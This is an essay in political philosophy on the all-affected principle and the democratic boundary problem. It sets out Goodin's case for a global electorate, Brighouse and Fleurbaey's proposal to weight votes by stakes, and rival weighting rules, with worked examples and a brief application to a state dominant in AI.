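# Influence in proportion to stakes: the all-affected principle, affected foreigners and a state dominant in AI

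## The all-affected principle and why it seems to include everyone

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a democratic decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, a survey of the debate, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The modern discussion owes most to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately gave reasons for doubting it.

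The example of a dam shows the principle's appeal. Suppose a country plans to dam a river just inside its border, and the reservoir will flood farmland in the country upstream. The citizens of the country building the dam get the electricity. They also elect the parliament that approves the dam, and can vote that parliament out. The farmers who lose their fields have no vote in those elections. Even if officials counted every vote correctly, many people would feel that the decision was not fully democratic.

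The Swedish philosopher Arrhenius discusses a real case of this kind in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Barsebäck was a nuclear power plant on the south coast of Sweden, across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes, through their parliament, controlled where the plant was built, how it was maintained and whether it closed. But all of Copenhagen lay within forty kilometres of it, and Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Arrhenius adds an invented case in which the United States holds a referendum on where to test nuclear weapons. The tests can take place either above the Nevada desert, where the fallout would hit only Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it onto Mexicans. American voters choose the border. Anyone who thinks that the right group of voters is simply the citizens of the state must find nothing undemocratic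 in this decision.

### A vote needs a list of voters

Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the *demos*, and they call the question of who belongs in it the *boundary problem*. (Robert Goodin, the political philosopher whose argument takes up most of what follows, dislikes the second name. A boundary is first of all a line on a map, he complains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, so the name suggests that location should settle who may vote.)

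A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. Suppose a referendum were held on whether the upstream farmers may vote on the dam. If only citizens of the building country took part, the farmers would already be excluded. If the farmers took part too, someone would have admitted them before anyone had agreed to it. An earlier referendum on who may vote in this one would have the same problem, and so would any referendum before that. Arrhenius gives Northern Ireland as a current example. An old-style Unionist would want a referendum in the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would regard those boundaries as a kind of gerrymandering. They can disagree about this even if both are sincere democrats.

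Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article did much to open the subject, concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes over boundaries, and Dahl came close to agreeing. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, think this pessimism comes from conflating three complaints. One is the procedural complaint that a decision is democratic only if people chose the rules behind it democratically, and the rules behind those rules, and so on without end. Their counterexample is a monarch who, about to lose power, decrees that everyone shall have an equal chance to argue and to vote. The people then deliberate and reach a unanimous decision. That decision is democratic, although nobody voted on the monarch's rule.

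Another complaint is conceptual, that the meaning of "democracy" does not tell us who should be in the demos. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson are willing to grant this. They resist the remaining complaint, that even the reasons for valuing democracy are no guide. If democracy is worth having because it gives people some influence over what happens to them, then we know something about who should vote, namely the people to whom it happens. I think this argument survives the regress. Although we cannot settle who belongs to the demos by voting, we can argue for an answer from the reasons for having a democracy, as Goodin does.

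### From "affected" to "everyone"

Goodin begins his argument, in the 2007 article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", by pointing out that if democratic theory has no rule for who belongs to the demos, any demos will do. Dahl had already pressed this point against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who left each people to define itself. Dahl observed that if the members of the Soviet Politburo had voted fairly among themselves, Schumpeter would have had to call the Soviet Union a democracy. Goodin comments, in a passage Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson quote, that Dahl found this arrangement undemocratic as well as absurd. Anyone who agrees must think that some ways of composing the demos are more democratic than others.

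Most states decide who may vote by territory and nationality. An anonymous blogger's page-by-page notes on the article, *Goodin, Robert. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives"* (2021), report Goodin's argument that territory makes some sense because people who live close together usually affect one another. But nearness is then only a stand-in for those effects, and we should go by the effects when the two don't match. For example, a national fishing quota binds only the country's own fishermen, yet it also changes the catch of foreign fishermen.

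Angell and Huseby (2020) note in *The All Affected Principle* that any complete version of the principle has to specify whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect a person's interests for that person to count as affected. Goodin's conclusion depends on this choice.

The first reading gives a vote to everyone actually affected by the decision. Suppose the parliament can build its dam in an inland valley, which would drown villages at home, or at the border, which would drown the foreign farms. The farmers have a claim to vote only if the parliament picks the border. So nobody can draw up the register of voters until the result is in, and the result depends on who is on the register. If there are enough farmers to swing the vote, no electorate satisfies the principle. If they vote, they defeat the border site and are unaffected, so they should have been excluded. If they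 don't vote, the border site wins and they lose their farms, so they should have been included.

Lagerspetz (2015) criticizes the principle in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* but accepts this step. He reduces the case to two people, A and B, and two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Surely both have an interest in the choice, whichever way it goes. So the register has to include everyone whom *any* available option would affect. For the dam, that means both the villagers and the farmers.

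This expansion is modest as long as the list of options is fixed, because an official could go through the list in advance and write down who stands to gain or lose. But somebody has to choose what goes on the list. The parliament is choosing between two dam sites, when it could have been choosing between a dam, a gas plant and imported power, or between a dam and a vaccination programme on another continent. Setting the agenda is itself a decision, and often the most important one. A farmer gains little from a vote between two sites if both dams would flood her fields. By the same reasoning as before, everyone whom any possible agenda would affect should have a say over the agenda, including the children who might have been vaccinated. Lagerspetz makes the point in terms of resources. Any dollar, or any hour of someone's time, could be put to another use, so people everywhere have a potential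 interest in how it is spent.

Goodin accepts this implication. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, he wrote that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...".

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would include everyone who "probably will be affected by any possible decision", whatever agenda that decision might come from. "Probably" here describes only how likely an option is to affect a person if someone adopts it. It therefore excludes people whom the border dam would affect only through some freak chain of events. But the options and agendas still range over everything possible, and almost anyone would probably feel the effects of some option on some agenda.

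One could instead count only the people whom the parliament's likely choice would affect. This gives a much smaller demos, but it brings back a milder form of the earlier circularity. If the border site has an 80 per cent chance of being chosen when the farmers don't vote and a 10 per cent chance when they do, then whether the dam will probably affect them depends on whether they vote.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

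Many readers would take a world vote on everything as proof that the argument had gone wrong. Goodin's best defence is to ask what they would put in its place. If history and shared feeling determine the demos, as he says communitarians believe, then a community in which one person in a thousand has the vote is no less democratic than one in which every adult has it. The campaigns to enfranchise workers, women, African-Americans and Australian Aborigines may have been just, but nobody could have defended them on democratic grounds. Goodin finds this harder to accept than a global electorate. He also regards the all-affected principle as itself democratic, because it counts all interests equally.

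The expansive reading also has a practical advantage. Critics had worried that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision, such as one for a dam and another for the school next to it. If nearly everyone belongs in every demos, one electoral register will be enough for all decisions.

Goodin says that including people whom a decision does not affect does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the people with something at stake will decide.

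Goodin's argument is weaker than it looks, even if unaffected people vote at random. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people but is also voted on by a million others. If the million vote by coin-toss, the gap between the two sides will typically be around a thousand votes. The affected thousand would then lose about one time in six even if they all wanted the same thing. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about four times in ten. People with nothing at stake might stay at home, which would rescue the argument. But Lagerspetz's main complaint is that they do vote, and that they vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, and "nosy preferences" about how other people should live. If such votes split the million 50.05 to 49.95 percent, that is enough to offset a unanimous thousand. Goodin concedes in a footnote that non-random votes of this kind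 would be a cause for concern. Lagerspetz also argues that if over-inclusion were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without wronging it democratically, so long as the annexed people kept their votes.

That a world electorate is unrealistic is a less serious objection. Goodin grants that the system of sovereign states may make it politically impossible, that language is a barrier, and that people's limited sympathy for strangers may even make it undesirable in the world as it is. None of this shows that the ideal is mistaken. In *Global democracy* (2010), Goodin adds that sceptics misunderstand how democracy grows. They imagine a global version of the Reform Acts, the British statutes that widened the franchise in the nineteenth century, but those came very late in Britain's own democratization.

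### What to do if the world cannot vote

Goodin wrote in 2007 that if the ideal is "wildly impractical", we should look for feasible arrangements that come closest to it. The anonymous notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests* report two such arrangements.

One option is to limit what a demos may decide. An electorate that leaves out people its decisions could affect should decide only matters in which its own members have a direct interest. The building country could still flood its own valleys, but it would lose the authority to flood its neighbour's. In his 2011 paper, Goodin supports related limits. He argues that because future generations cannot vote in today's elections, today's majorities have duties towards them that no vote can cancel. He treats basic rights similarly, since whatever reason we have for counting votes at all is also a reason not to put genocide to a vote.

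The other fallback is compensation. A globally agreed body of law, rather than a world government, would let people who suffer from a decision claim payment, so the farmers would get money for their fields.

Either arrangement would greatly improve the farmers' position, but neither gives them a vote. Compensation lets them claim for damage afterwards instead of having a say in the decision. It also requires a court that the country doing the building will obey, and it works better for lost fields than for deaths.

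### A boundary principle that draws no boundary

The most damaging objection, which Lagerspetz states clearly, holds even if a world electorate is not absurd. People adopted the all-affected principle because they wanted a rule for drawing boundaries between one demos and another. Applied consistently, it puts everyone in every demos, so in the ideal case there are no boundaries to draw. In practice there must be some, and we have to find them by other means because a principle that includes everyone can't help us draw them.

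Goodin's talk of coming as close as possible to the ideal does not solve this problem. Lagerspetz argues that if the whole world cannot vote on the dam, the nation is not necessarily the next best electorate. The reasons that rule out a world vote may also count against a national one, and the right level may be a village or a river valley. We would need a measure of closeness to say which arrangement is closest to the ideal.

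Arrhenius offers a partial reply by separating a normative ideal from a decision method. His example is utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being. Nobody can calculate the welfare effects of every act, so utilitarians rely on rules of thumb, but they can still use the ideal to judge which rules are better. Perhaps the all-affected principle can help us judge electorates in the same way. Lagerspetz answers that utilitarians can rank imperfect options because well-being, as they conceive it, comes in amounts. A principle that sorts people only into affected and unaffected does not provide amounts to compare.

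This seems right as far as it goes. "Everyone" is a coherent answer to the boundary problem, but it doesn't help someone choose between two electorates that both leave people out. The objection also has much less force against more modest uses of the principle. Fung and Gray describe one as a "democratic tripwire": if a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, which can be done without a complete list of voters. Lagerspetz himself keeps a right to be heard, through consultation, complaint or lawsuit, for anyone whose life a decision significantly affects.

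Fung and Gray find that versions of the principle differ over which organisations and decisions it covers, what kind of influence people get, how that influence is distributed, what counts as being affected, and how much the principle has to justify. Goodin's argument uses the broadest definition of being affected and gives everyone an equal vote. The main rivals offer ways to avoid his conclusion. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give people power in proportion to their stakes. Others would set a threshold below which an effect earns no say, or give a veto to people whose vital interests are in danger. Some would create separate constituencies for separate issues, so that a river, for example, has its own electorate. Defenders of the all-subjected principle would give equal votes to those who are subject to the law, although Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*,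 argue that this works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

In setting out his doubts in 1970, Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in United States elections because the results had such profound consequences for his country. That remark would be much more serious if applied to a state dominant in AI, meaning one whose lead lets its decisions shape the lives of people abroad who cannot effectively resist or opt out. Its voters and officials would be deciding for billions of foreigners, much as the dam-builders decide for the farmers. Saying that everyone on earth should vote on everything would not give those foreigners any influence they could use, while counting only citizens would leave them, like the farmers, with no say.

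## The case for influence in proportion to stakes

On Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle, the decision to build the dam affects both the farmers upstream and a stranger on another continent, who may pay a fraction of a cent less for aluminium foil if a smelter buys the electricity. Each of them therefore gets one vote. This seems absurd largely because the stranger's vote counts as much as a farmer's. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) give up that equality and propose a different principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes."

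A person's stake in a decision is how much better or worse her interests would fare under one option than another. Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, understand interests in terms of human flourishing rather than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake in it. They use "power" to mean any kind of institutional influence, such as a vote, a veto or a right to leave.

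Suppose votes are weighted by stakes, and losing a farm counts for 10,000 units and cheaper foil for one. A thousand farmers would then have ten million votes, and a million foil-buyers would have one million. In Lagerspetz's example, a million people with nothing at stake could outvote a thousand who had a great deal at stake. With weighted votes, the farmers win if they agree, even if all the foil-buyers vote against them out of prejudice or carelessness.

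Brighouse and Fleurbaey infer that everyone with a positive stake should have some power and that people with no stake should have none. Democratic theorists usually ask who belongs in the demos and then, separately, how to divide power among its members. A rule of proportion settles both questions and makes membership a matter of degree. Nearly everything may still affect nearly everyone, but most people would have next to no say in most decisions.

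Treating stakes as a matter of degree also gives us a way to rank two electorates that both leave people out, which Lagerspetz found missing. We can compare how much of the total stake each electorate includes. In the example, the farmers hold ten-elevenths of it and the foil-buyers one-eleventh, although there are a thousand foil-buyers for every farmer.

One problem with proportional influence is that tiny stakes add up. A hundred million foil-buyers would have a hundred million votes and could drown the farms for a fraction of a cent each. Anyone who finds that intolerable will want a threshold or a veto as well. The principle is also incompatible with Goodin's single electoral register, since officials would need new weights for each decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not claim that this is easy. They offer the principle as a guideline, and care more that power rises with stakes than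 that it does so in exact proportion.

### Equal votes, local government and rights

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people already accept the principle in many places without naming it. In a national election, they say, citizens have roughly comparable stakes, so influence in proportion to stakes is also equal influence, and everyone gets one vote.

Local government makes sense if the people with most at stake in local matters should decide them. It is harder to explain if democracy means equal power, because then, they argue, all the citizens of the world should take every important decision together. Goodin's argument led to the same conclusion. No state works like this. Every election so far has given people unequal weights, usually one for those on the electoral register and zero for everyone else.

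A referendum in Stockholm shows how crude it can be to give people either one vote or none. *Democracy and the Common Good*, a thesis on voting by stakes (Berndt Rasmussen 2013), describes the city's 2006 vote on whether to make a congestion tax permanent. About 53 per cent said yes. People in the surrounding municipalities complained that they drove into the city too, and 14 of the 25 municipalities held their own votes on roughly the same question. About 60 per cent of those voters said no. Pooling all the ballots would have given a majority of about 52.5 per cent against the tax. Proportional weights would have given a daily commuter more votes than someone who drove in twice a year, whether or not they lived in the city. Neither the city's count nor the pooled one makes that distinction, so we can't tell from either which side should have won.

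Individual rights are the most ambitious special case of the principle that power should be proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive both rights and democracy from this principle, whereas theorists often treat rights as an external limit on democracy because majority rule can override them. If only one person has a stake in what she thinks, where she lives or whether someone beats her, the principle gives her all the power over it. If her conduct affects other people, as when she pollutes their air, they get a share of the power, and liberal rights end at roughly the same point.

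But other people have stakes in some of the choices that rights protect. Berndt Rasmussen adapts a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a woman is deciding whether to marry a suitor. If votes are proportional to stakes and he would gain more from the marriage than she would lose, he outvotes her and she must marry him. Berndt Rasmussen suggests that officials could ignore a person's stake when counting it would threaten someone else's autonomy. This protects the woman, but it relies on a prior judgment that the choice is hers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, and that a liberal theory would give great weight to a person's control over her own marriage. That is a reasonable way to measure stakes, but the woman's right to decide then helps to set the weights, so we can't also derive the right from the weights. Their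 derivation of rights works best for matters like freedom of thought, in which other people have little or no legitimate stake.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply the principle to every decision, from "scratching one's nose" to "pushing the nuclear button", including decisions within firms, families and religious groups. They doubt that a right to leave a group makes up for having no say in it. Leaving a job is expensive, and easier divorce helps mostly by giving the weaker partner more bargaining power within the marriage.

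They also write that the principle "cries out for" some sort of world government, since many decisions now have global effects. They say little about what it would look like, and the inference is weaker than the phrase suggests. Proportional influence requires that people abroad have power over the decisions that affect them. A world parliament could give them that power, but so could votes in the deciding country's own institutions, limited to those decisions. Sweden could have given Danes weighted votes on the Barsebäck reactors without any government above the two countries.

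### Equal respect, and Mill's extra votes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer three arguments for making influence proportional to stakes. One starts from equal respect, which is also the usual ground for giving everyone one vote. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people have interests in matters they can only settle together, and that equal consideration of those interests requires equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that he tacitly assumes equal stakes. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people who hardly care about the outcome overrule people whose lives depend on it, and it is hard to see how that respects the losers. They add that equal respect can be greater or smaller. A central government that decides every village's affairs by national vote treats all villagers equally, but it respects all of them less than a government that leaves village matters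 to the villages.

Angell and Huseby accept this argument, though they reject other parts of the view. Posner and Weyl, in *Voting Squared*, also object that equal votes ignore the strength of people's interests, but they list weighted voting among the remedies that fail.

John Stuart Mill also proposed unequal votes. He wanted to give educated people several votes because he thought they understood the issues better and judged them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call his scheme unacceptable because knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. An expert may know which policy will achieve a given goal without understanding what others need, or wanting them to have it. Mill's scheme would give extra votes on the dam to the hydrologist who surveyed the river. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme, she has no votes if nothing in her life depends on the dam,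 while a farmer whose life does depend on it has thousands, even if he never finished school. She can still influence the result by persuading the farmers with good reasons, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard as entirely legitimate.

They are more concerned about fame, manipulation, threats, bribes and the influence of large organisations. In principle, they think these should count towards a person's share of power, so that someone with a lot of such influence would get fewer votes. They admit that nobody knows how to make this adjustment. In practice, they would suppress this kind of influence as far as possible and apply the principle only to formal power.

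A defender of equal votes can still say that one person, one vote is a public sign of equal standing, whatever the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey share a similar concern elsewhere in their article, where they refuse to grade ordinary adults by moral competence partly because an officially low grade would hurt people. An officially low stake would probably hurt less, because a woman with few votes on the dam may have many on the motorway behind her house, and neither number measures her worth. This is less comforting to someone who has few votes on nearly every decision.

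A little evidence suggests that people do not find such weights insulting. Berndt Rasmussen reports a 2011 experiment in which Dimdins and colleagues described to participants a proposed construction site in a city. Some residents had more at stake than others because of the value of their flats or their distance from the site. Participants ranked several voting schemes by their own views of fairness, wisdom and the greater good, and preferred those that gave more votes to groups with higher stakes. The case was hypothetical, though, and the result depended on participants accepting the stakes as described.

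### Autonomy

A person has more autonomy if she alone decides matters that concern only her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this idea to shared matters and think people with more at stake should have more power over them. If everybody had an equal say in everything, people would be equally autonomous, but none would have much autonomy, because the collective would control every part of each person's life.

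Berndt Rasmussen gives the example of a pub with one screen, where customers vote on whether to watch golf or football on Friday, whether to pay an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. The customers fall into three groups of about equal size. One badly wants to watch football, another refuses to pay a fee, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups mildly prefer the opposite. With equal votes, the pub shows golf, charges a fee and allows smoking, and nobody comes on Friday. Each group has won two votes it hardly cared about and lost the one that mattered to it. Weighting votes by stakes reverses all three results if each group's stake in its own issue is larger than the other two groups' combined stakes in it.

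Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and say that, compared with equal power over everything, proportional power is "bound to enhance autonomy". That is true in the pub, where each group has the largest stake in some issue, but it isn't true of every individual. Suppose the local bus route matters more to a pensioner than any other public question, but matters even more to all the other passengers, who need it to get to work. If votes are weighted by stake, she has less say over the route than each of them, rather than an equal say. If her stake is below average on every other question too, she loses power on all of them. So the argument from autonomy supports proportion as a general policy, most strongly for people with a great deal at stake in a particular decision, like the farmers, but it doesn't show that each person would gain control over her own life.

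### A theorem about good outcomes

The remaining argument concerns results. Let Iᵢ(x) be a number measuring how well person i's interests fare under option x. Let f be a function that rises as I rises, but by less and less (mathematicians call this shape concave), so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. A view on which the best option has the largest sum of these f-values is called prioritarian, since it gives priority to the worse off. Now give each person the following weight in a vote between x and y:

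wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that better serves her own interests, the option with more weighted votes always has the larger sum of f(I).

The proof takes a few lines. Each person who fares better under x casts f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) votes for x, and each person who fares better under y casts f(Iᵢ(y)) − f(Iᵢ(x)) votes for y. Subtract the votes for y from the votes for x. The subtraction reverses the sign of every vote for y, so each person contributes f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) to the difference, whichever way she voted. People who fare equally well under both options contribute zero. Therefore

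votes for x − votes for y = Σf(Iᵢ(x)) − Σf(Iᵢ(y))

and x wins exactly when its sum is the larger one. If the sums are equal, the vote is a tie, and by the prioritarian standard it doesn't matter which option wins.

For example, let f be the square root and let one poor person and two rich people choose between x and y.

| | Interests under x | Interests under y | Square roots | Weight | Votes for |
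|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 16 | 1 | 4 and 1 | 3 | x |
| Rich person | 81 | 100 | 9 and 10 | 1 | y |
| Rich person | 81 | 100 | 9 and 10 | 1 | y |

Option x wins by 3 votes to 2, although two of the three people prefer y and y has the larger plain total, 201 against 178. The square roots add up to 22 under x and 21 under y, so x has the higher prioritarian sum, and the option with the higher prioritarian sum must win the vote.

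The poor person wins even though she has less at stake than each rich person. Her interests differ by 15 units between the options, and each rich person's by 19. If f left the numbers unchanged, each person's weight would equal that difference, and y would win by 38 votes to 15. Berndt Rasmussen also sets out this version, in which the vote always selects the option with the larger total well-being. The result also depends on how much priority f gives the worse off, so whoever chooses f decides this vote. Taking a square root means raising a number to the power 0.5. With the power 0.7, which gives the worse off less priority, y wins by about 6.9 to 6.0.

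Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a theory of justice should shape the weights. They point out that property qualifications once adjusted votes for wealth in the opposite direction, favouring the rich, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They add that an egalitarian society would have no poor people and much less need to adjust for wealth. Angell and Huseby object to building justice into the weights at all.

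The theorem is easy to overstate, because its weights consist of the same numbers as the sum that the vote is supposed to maximise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves call it little more than another illustration of a familiar idea, that comparing gains and losses across people gets rid of many voting problems. The result is interesting because officials can put those comparisons into the weights of the votes and then let people vote.

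The most important assumption is that people vote for their own interests. Suppose the poor person wrongly believes that y is better for her. Then y wins by 5 votes to 0, and her extra votes go to the option that harms her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that good public deliberation will correct such factual mistakes. They are not worried about voters who put the social good ahead of their own, because if x really is the better option, a public-spirited voter either votes for x already or switches to it from y, and so can only add to its lead. This holds as long as she judges the social good by the same standard that set the weights. A public-spirited poor person who believed in maximising the plain total would give her three votes to y.

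Berndt Rasmussen tries to weaken the assumption. She argues that with many voters, and under some further conditions, the weighted vote will almost certainly select the best option even if people are on average only somewhat better than chance at identifying it.

The theorem also requires everyone with a stake to vote, because when votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, anyone who abstains takes her whole stake out of the count. Under equal votes, though, abstention can help. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40 per cent minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the indifferent 60 per cent stay at home.

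The theorem also covers only the options on the ballot, so it doesn't solve the agenda problem that led Goodin to argue for a world electorate. Its proof concerns voting weight, which can differ from voting power, the chance of changing the result.

### Why the weights must change with the options

Someone may care a great deal whether the dam is built at the border or in the inland valley, but not at all whether the inland dam is made of earth or concrete. If her votes were based on her average stake, she would have too few on the site and too many on the material. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore give each person a separate weight for every pair of options.

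This also removes cycles, a classic defect of majority rule in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Berndt Rasmussen illustrates this with three friends choosing dinner. The numbers measure how much well-being each friend would get.

| | Abby | Beth | Charlie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Restaurant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
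| Order in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With one vote each, cooking beats the restaurant by two to one, the restaurant beats ordering in by two to one, and ordering in beats cooking by two to one, so no option beats both of the others. If votes are instead weighted by each person's stakes in each pair of options, Abby and Charlie have one vote each for cooking over the restaurant, and Beth has two against. That contest is a tie, and so are the other two. Since the three options also have equal totals, the friends may as well draw lots.

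Now suppose Beth would get 3 from the restaurant instead of 2. If each friend's fixed weight were the gap between their best and worst dinners, Abby and Charlie would have two votes each and Beth three. Cooking would beat the restaurant by 4 to 3, the restaurant would beat ordering in by 5 to 2, and ordering in would beat cooking by 5 to 2, so unequal votes alone don't stop the cycle. If the weights were instead set separately for each pair, by the gap between the two dinners being compared, the restaurant would beat both cooking and ordering in by 3 to 2. It also has the largest total.

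The options can't beat one another in a circle because, by the theorem, each option has a single number, its sum of f(I), and beats every option with a smaller number. For the same reason, no series of votes can lead the group, step by step, to something that everyone likes less than what they started with, which can happen under ordinary majority rule.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of apparently mild conditions. Weighted voting breaks the condition that the group's choice between two options should depend only on how each person ranks those two. Berndt Rasmussen is happy to drop this condition, since how much people stand to gain or lose is surely relevant to the choice. She finds a more practical problem, which is that people can trade votes or vote tactically when there are three or more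 options, and the weighted vote may then miss the best one. In a vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting against her real preference once the officials have set the weights.

### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an official who knows everyone's stakes well enough to hand out the votes still can't just announce the best option, because stakes show the intensity of people's interests but not their direction. In the example with the square roots, she could know that the weights are 3, 1 and 1 without knowing who favours what. If the poor person and one rich person want the same thing, it wins by 4 to 1, but she needs the ballots to find that out.

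The official does need to know how well off each person would be under the two options, not just the size of the gap, though she need not know which level goes with which option. The poor person's gap of 15 units, between 1 and 16, earns three votes, while the same gap between 85 and 100 would earn a rich person less than one.

An official could plausibly know that a new road matters most to the people living beside it without knowing which outcome they want, since some will welcome the access and others dread the noise. Such ignorance is less plausible for the dam. An official who knows that a farmer would lose her fields can usually guess how the farmer will vote, unless she was hoping to sell anyway. Brighouse and Fleurbaey have another reason for voting, which applies even when the official knows what people want. People have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised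 as able to do so, and an official who decides for them damages that interest even if she decides correctly. How she could measure their stakes is a separate and large problem.

### Trustees for those who cannot vote

To include people who have a stake but cannot vote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive proportional power from two more basic ideas: that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and that people should represent themselves whenever they can, out of respect for their autonomy. When they can't, their share of the power should go to the trustee most likely to take correct account of their interests. Young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and future generations all need trustees, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention that animals might too.

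Under the proportional view, a person with only some competence would keep part of her share of influence, and a trustee would use the rest. This would apply only where there is a publicly defensible test of competence, such as age for children. Everyone above the threshold would count as fully competent. Prisoners should usually keep the vote, since they have a stake in the laws they will live under after release.

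On the main political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread children's share of the vote equally over the whole electorate rather than give it to their parents. They argue that parents may be good judges of a child's immediate needs but have no special insight into her long-term political interests. They think the case for spreading the share equally is even stronger for future generations.

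Suppose a thousand adults and 250 children have equal stakes, and the adults divide the children's votes equally. Each adult then casts 1.25 votes instead of one, and every result stays the same. The children gain nothing unless some adults vote on their behalf, but the theorem assumed that adults vote in their own interest. The same holds for future people, however much they have at stake. A separate trustee casting 250 votes for the children could change results, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not propose one for general elections.

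The farmers upstream, by contrast, are competent adults who know what they want, and they have no vote only because the building country's law gives them none. A member of that country's parliament might look after their interests well, but on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that would not be enough, because people who can represent themselves should have the power to do so.

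## Rival rules for setting the weights

If the country building the dam agreed to give the upstream farmers votes, it would still have to decide how many. There are three main proposals. Angell and Huseby would base a person's weight in each decision only on how much it affects her. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, would give everyone in the world the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who are badly off. A farmer's influence over the dam could therefore depend only on how much it affects her fields, or also on what else she has at stake elsewhere, or also on how poor she is.

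### A separate weight for each decision

Angell and Huseby start from personal autonomy. People should direct their own lives, and where a decision is unavoidably collective, they should at least share in making it. How much a decision affects someone depends on how many of her interests it touches, how important they are to her, and how much it helps or harms them. Offensive interests, such as an interest in hurting other people, don't count. The weight of her vote is her share of the total effect on everyone. If the dam harms a farmer by 10,000 units and the effects on everybody add up to 11 million, she holds 1/1,100 of the vote.

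They illustrate the rule with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. The stakes in brackets are invented.

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (10) | No (2) | No (2) |
| B | No (2) | Yes (10) | No (2) |
| C | No (2) | No (2) | Yes (10) |

With one vote each, every proposal loses by two to one, and each person is defeated on the only question she cares much about. If stakes set the weights, every proposal passes by 10 to 4, because the large stake is bigger than the two small ones combined. If each small stake were 6 instead of 2, every proposal would fail by 12 to 10.

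The table, like the similar case of the pub, is a good argument against equal votes, but it doesn't help us choose between the weighting rules. A, B and C each have 14 units at stake in all. Suppose each had a single vote to divide in proportion to her stakes, as Goodin and Tanasoca propose. A would cast ten-fourteenths of a vote on X and two-fourteenths on each of the others, B and C would do the equivalent, and all three proposals would pass again.

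The two rules can give different results when some people have more at stake overall than others. Suppose three further decisions matter as much to A as X does, and she faces opponents on all of them, while B and C have no stake in any. A's stakes now add up to 44, so she can put only 10/44 of a vote, about 0.23, behind X. B and C still cast about 0.29 between them against it, so X fails, even though it matters exactly as much to A, B and C as it did before. Under Angell and Huseby's rule, A's stakes in other decisions do not affect her say over X.

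### An equal total for everyone

Goodin and Tanasoca think that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. Their article is about dual citizens, who may vote in two countries although nobody may vote twice in the same election. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015), a short summary of the article, describes a comparable law that would let a Texan living in Pennsylvania vote in both states while a native Pennsylvanian voted in only one. Such a law might be valid but would be unfair.

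On their rule, someone who owns property in Australia and the United States may vote in both countries, but her fractions of a vote must add up to the same total as everyone else's. They compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which don't entitle anyone to a larger income. Angell and Huseby answer that voting power isn't scarce the way money is. I lose nothing if you have a say in a decision that doesn't affect me. The comparison seems fair for someone who buys holiday homes in ten countries, but it is much less fair to a farmer when other people are deciding about her river, her hospital and the mine behind her house, because she never chose to have so much at stake.

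A person's power over the world also depends on where she votes, because some states are more powerful than others. Angell and Huseby build their main counterexample on this. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden. Their lives are about equally autonomous, and each is affected only by the decisions of his or her own state. Then each falls in love with someone in Australia and starts travelling there, so both acquire an interest in Australian rules on borders and dual citizenship. Albert already has more power over the world than Brita, because France is a nuclear power with more influence than Sweden. To equalise their power, Australia would have to give him a smaller vote than her, although its rules matter equally to both. Angell and Huseby call this resource fetishism, an attachment to equal shares of voting power regardless of what they do for people's lives. They add that Goodin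 and Tanasoca give no clear account of how to measure a state's power, so the example has to be somewhat speculative.

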